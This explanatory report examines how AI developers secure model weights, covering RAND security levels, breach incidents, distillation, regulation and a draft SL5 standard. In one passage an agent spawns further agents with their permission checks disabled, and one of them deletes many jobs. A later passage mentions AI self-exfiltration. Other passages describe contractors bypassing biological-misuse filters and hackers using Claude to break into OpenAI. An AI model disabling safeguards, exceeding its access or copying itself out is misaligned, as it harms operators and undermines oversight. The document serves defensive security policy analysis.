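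Lesser breaches have happened. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it, through a tip from an outsider. The contractors could use the model but did not reach the weights, as rud.is notes. The incident shows that restricted interfaces can protect the weights even when unauthorized people get in, and that Anthropic's own monitoring missed the intruders.

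Another incident in the August report involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents, and found out only because of the deletion. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this. RAND assumes in its definition that an insider is a person, but an agent with access to sensitive systems poses much the same problem, and an attacker who took control of one would gain that access.

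In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, so this was a test by friendly hackers and not a crime. The break-in shows how much a very small team can now achieve, but it does not by itself show that the weights were within reach, since at SL3 an intruder should still face another independent layer.

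RAND's scale grades attackers by their people, time and money. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says that AI carried out or directed most of the hacking operations it describes, and that the people behind such operations range from state services to lone individuals. If AI does the work of skilled staff, a team with a lone professional's budget can attack like a criminal group. A company that met every SL3 measure on RAND's 2024 list might then be less secure against attackers with a given budget than RAND expected.

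### Why companies stop near SL3

The measures above SL3 interfere with researchers' work. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Each measure could slow the development of new models. Researchers run fewer experiments when they can't freely copy, inspect and modify a model, and a company in a close race may worry more about that delay than about a theft, which it might never notice.

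Anthropic has begun to measure how much productivity it would lose by working under extreme security. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), a public list of goals that it does not treat as firm commitments, describes a prototype of its main research work under these conditions. The company originally planned to finish this phase by 15 May 2026, then moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements first. At the time it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built test environments, mainly to measure the productivity loss, and had not concentrated on physical security to match. The update gives no figure for the loss. Anthropic does plan to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, and RAND's data centre design also seems most practical for that use.

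Putting ordinary improvements first is defensible, since attackers will choose the easiest way in and an isolated laboratory is of little use if the same weights are also stored somewhere less secure. The schedule is harder to defend, because Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of its list of improvements by July 2027 but thinks that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of that year. That capability is close to the point at which its own policy recommends SL4 for everyone.

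Serving customers also makes weights harder to protect, because a company that sells access to a model needs copies of it in many data centres. Anthropic warned in its August report that new computing sites come from providers whose security varies. Holding back the most dangerous version of a model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of copies worth stealing. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to invited users because it was so good at hacking, then released Fable 5 to the public with stronger filters. rud.is points out that the two have identical weights. Someone who stole them from a site serving Fable would have Mythos without the filters.

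Anthropic's argument about rivals has some merit. If two companies have equally capable models and one guards its weights badly, a thief can steal from that one, and the other company's expensive defences do the world little good. The argument is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a thief couldn't get an equally capable model elsewhere. It also doesn't explain the failure to take cheaper steps. Anthropic could fully monitor agents on sensitive clusters and set stricter limits on who can reach the weights without waiting for OpenAI. Neuberger's complaint about spending is strongest for measures like these, which cost money and cause some inconvenience but don't require a company to stop serving customers.

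### What secure weights leave open

Even a company at SL5 would have to send its model's answers to customers, and a rival could collect a large number of them and train another model to imitate them. This practice, called distillation, is cheap and requires no break-in, though the copy is usually incomplete. US agencies warned about it in September 2026.

According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the imitator clearly better at dangerous tasks in coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic tries to prevent this by hiding some of the most instructive text. It shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model shortens and rewrites Fable 5's comments between the steps of a task. To test the defences, Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts. These models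 improved clearly less at coding and hacking than models trained on unaltered text, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

As companies check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, anyone who wants a frontier model without safeguards has fewer alternatives to stealing one. Anthropic lists this among the reasons it expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. Companies that tighten limits on what customers can extract should therefore also strengthen protection for the weights.

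Open-weight models also limit what weight security can achieve. Guarding a model's weights can keep a dangerous ability from criminals or states only until anyone can download another model with the same ability. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by some months. A post on rud.is claims that one of them, GLM 5.3, already equals Mythos 5, but it gives no test results to support this.

Those months can be valuable. Anthropic kept its strongest hacking model from general release while its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in critical software. A thief who obtained the weights during that period could have searched for the same flaws before they were repaired.

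## How have governments and standards writers used the report?

None of the laws and codes described here names a RAND security level in its final text. The European Union came closest with a March 2025 draft code that made SL3 the minimum, but the final version dropped the reference. The levels have had a clearer effect on technical work, where an industry group has turned SL5 into a draft standard.

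### Laws and codes

| Text | What it asks for | RAND's levels | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Investment in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights | Not named | Voluntary |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports on who holds the weights and what protects them | Not named | Binding until January 2025 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | The same investment as in the 2023 commitments | Not named | Voluntary |
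| EU Code of Practice, third draft, March 2025 | Security that meets at least SL3 | Named | Draft only |
| EU Code of Practice, final text, July 2025 | Security against attackers that the company specifies, including insiders | Not named, but similar attackers | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Government help for companies against hackers and insiders | Not named | Policy for federal agencies |
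| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A published policy on securing unreleased weights | Not named | Binding on large developers |

President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government who possessed the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. No model was then known to have reached that threshold. The order set no minimum level of security, so developers only had to report the measures they had. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

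The Trump administration's AI Action Plan tells defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect their work. It also calls for technical standards to help data centres that serve the military and the intelligence agencies resist attacks by the most capable states. SL5 is meant to stop the same attackers, but these standards would cover the government's own use of AI, not the laboratories where companies train their models.

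SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The company chooses its own standard, but the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if the company doesn't follow its framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a company that discovered a spy agency had stolen its weights might not have to report it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that New York and Illinois have also passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

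The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The third draft of the code used the RAND report to define "adequate". Security would have had to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, and stop insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing. In the final text, each company sets its own security goal, which must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it expects. These are largely the attackers SL3 covers, so the final text keeps much of the draft's standard.

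The final code also lists its own measures, including encryption, confidential computing where appropriate, and a register of every device that stores weights. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. Unlike California, the code requires companies to report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. They have five days to do so. The code exempts any model less capable than one already free to download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

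Three frontier AI bills are before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Their comparison of the bills mentions no rule on protecting weights. The sponsors' announcement of one of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, doesn't mention one either (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

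The bills could still affect weight security indirectly. The SAFE AI Act would let the government set safety standards and place evaluators inside companies, so a regulator might be able to require a security level and check it. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, and good security could become a condition of approval. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version provided for risk-management frameworks and independent audits, which could examine security without setting a minimum. Approval at release would come late for protecting weights, because a thief can take them as soon as the company has trained the model. The SAFE AI Act's tests would start earlier, before a company used the model internally.

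### How much of this comes from RAND?

Official texts covered the theft of model weights before RAND's final report came out. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would protect unreleased weights. In October 2023, the G7 countries listed weights among the things developers should secure, and the British government included protecting them in a list of recommended safety practices. The companies at the Seoul summit repeated the White House promise in nearly the same words just before RAND published the final report.

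Securing model weights was already on the agenda when RAND published its report in 2024, and the report cited the safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published the year before. RAND had the more modest aim of helping companies and policymakers share an understanding of how security measures "translate into actual security", and it supplied a scale for this. The EU draft is the best evidence that policymakers found the scale useful, since it could state a minimum in a few words only because RAND had already defined it.

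The report's influence on the executive order is harder to judge. RAND staff helped draft the order, so RAND may have influenced its clause on weights independently of the report. Ideas could also have passed from the White House to the report, since RAND thanks Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House official, among the experts who contributed to it. The report's influence on the technical work is easier to trace because that work states where its levels come from.

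### A standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's highest security level into specific controls in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that the Institute for Security and Technology incubated with Coefficient Giving's support. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators took part in the technical work. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but say this doesn't imply endorsement. The document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) and is not binding.

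The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Its main use case is a company whose AI is close to automating AI research. The task force expects such a company to get more value from using its model internally than from selling access, which would make it easier to cut the model off from the internet. A company that also sold access would have to protect the copies serving customers in some other way, because the SL5 network has no outside connections.

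The controls are written as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds instructions for a particular purpose, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. NIST, the federal standards agency, is developing its own overlays for AI systems.

The SL5 draft adapts its building requirements from ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle some of their most sensitive secrets. Equipment connected to the protected network must sit in shielded rooms with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, double-door entrances and no wireless devices. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. Under the government's rules, officials approve the room and clear the staff, while the draft leaves both to the company.

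The SL5 draft turns RAND's recommendation of slow output channels into a specific control. Slow channels hinder theft because the weights are very large and would take a long time to copy out. The corresponding NIST control, SC-7(10), requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and test its defences at intervals it chooses, but doesn't prescribe a method. The SL5 draft requires hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave a "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network that holds the weights, so that theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. Transfers too large for this limit must leave on encrypted physical media.

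The draft gives no figure for the cap, because the right figure depends on the attacker and the size of the model. For example, suppose a model fills one terabyte, a tenth of it would be useful to a thief, and the company wants stealing that much to take ten years. The cap would then be 100 gigabytes over ten years, or about 317 bytes a second, which is roughly 50 English words. Thousands of AI researchers working inside the enclave would exceed this immediately.

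Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save bandwidth. The company could send out only the model's answers, without its reasoning, or combine results before sending them. The strong model could also send short experiment plans to weaker models outside, which would do the bulky work. A larger model allows a looser cap, but two enclaves with the same model need a shared cap, since a thief could take a different half from each. If the outputs a company needs are not much smaller than the weights, the control doesn't work, and they say in the draft that the company must find another control.

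The authors list many problems that they have not solved:

- Current AI chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends on the computer's main processor, and Nvidia's commercial threat model excludes physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add better features.
- Private background checks may not be good enough to catch a foreign agent without the government's help.
- Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned.
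- Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against states. Without them, a company might be unable to train one model across several sites.

The draft also has no measures specifically against an AI that tries to copy itself out, though its authors think many defences against states would help. Self-certification may be the most serious weakness for policymakers. A government that required SL5 would want more than a company's word that its building and staff were secure, and the authors ask whether private certification gives meaningful assurance.

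### Hardware built to hold weights

A purpose-built device, as well as better chips, could help address the hardware problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank the field's most important tasks. A "tamper-proof secure weight module", specialised hardware to guard weights against theft or misuse, came eighth. Confidential computing came fourth, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first.

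Banks already protect encryption keys in a similar way. A sealed device uses the key without ever releasing it, and may erase it if someone opens the case. Weights are much harder to seal in because a key takes up only a few dozen bytes, while a frontier model fills terabytes that many AI chips must read constantly. A weight module would therefore have to include those chips or protect every connection to them. This may be why the proposal ranks high for importance but not among the top six for cost-effectiveness, which include cheaper projects such as a library of security guidance.

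The ranking does not independently confirm RAND's approach, because Nevo and Lahav are among its authors. Lahav's company, Irregular, sells security testing and audits, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from several of the recommendations. The disclosure doesn't list the weight module among them, so this conflict matters more for the proposals on testing and auditing.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

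Neither a sealed module nor a cap on output would protect the techniques behind a model. At 317 bytes a second, a thief would need only a few seconds to send out a paragraph describing a new training method. RAND's follow-up report on protecting these techniques, published in July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), based on the same five grades of attacker.

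Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify several properties that make a technique hard to guard. It may be short enough to memorise, many employees may need it for their work, and it can exist in code, documents and people's heads at once. Outsiders can sometimes infer it from how a product behaves. A valuable technique can still be short. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

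The experts considered it highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs, to get information through people. For example, an employee may say too much at a conference or a party. RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that fewer people know a complete technique and fewer computers hold it.

A stolen technique is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief also needs data and skilled engineers to apply it. But a good technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published could have made each of their later models much more useful.

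ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and ISL3 adds formal classification of information and controls on insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects these levels to hurt productivity more than the equivalent levels for weights, because research depends on sharing ideas. RAND doesn't say which techniques deserve this protection. A company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how.

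The evidence is thinner than in the 2024 report. Only 20 experts took part, and half of them did not attend the workshop in person. They answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and the team combined the answers into a five-point score. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it was likely to succeed.

### Should the law require a level?

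A legal minimum for security would address two of the main reasons security is weak: companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and they fear falling behind careless rivals. A law would make every developer it covers bear similar costs, although foreign rivals might escape them. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other groups in urging the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). Their letter is about AI safety in general, but in it the groups complain that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own promises on security.

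A named level would also be easier to enforce than a duty to provide "adequate" protection. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) agree that specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but warn that they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Both risks apply to RAND's 167 measures, which predate today's AI agents and which RAND did not intend as a compliance checklist.

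Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and close supervision, then adding rules as regulators learn more. They assume that safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve them and that regulators lack expertise. They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The first assumption looks weak for the basics of weight security. Hardware login keys, encryption and central storage are well established, and RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, so a law could require these measures by name with little risk.

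The case for prescribing individual measures for SL4 or SL5 is much weaker, because the experts disagreed about what would work and some of the hardware does not exist. At those levels, a law could specify the attackers a company must withstand, let the company choose its methods and require outsiders to test the result. The EU's final code already includes the first two elements, though the company has considerable influence over which attackers are specified.

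Independent testing is the hardest part to arrange because testers need access to the systems they judge. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors also use internal access to examine how well the developers protect their model weights, regulators will have much better evidence than the disputed ratings that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.
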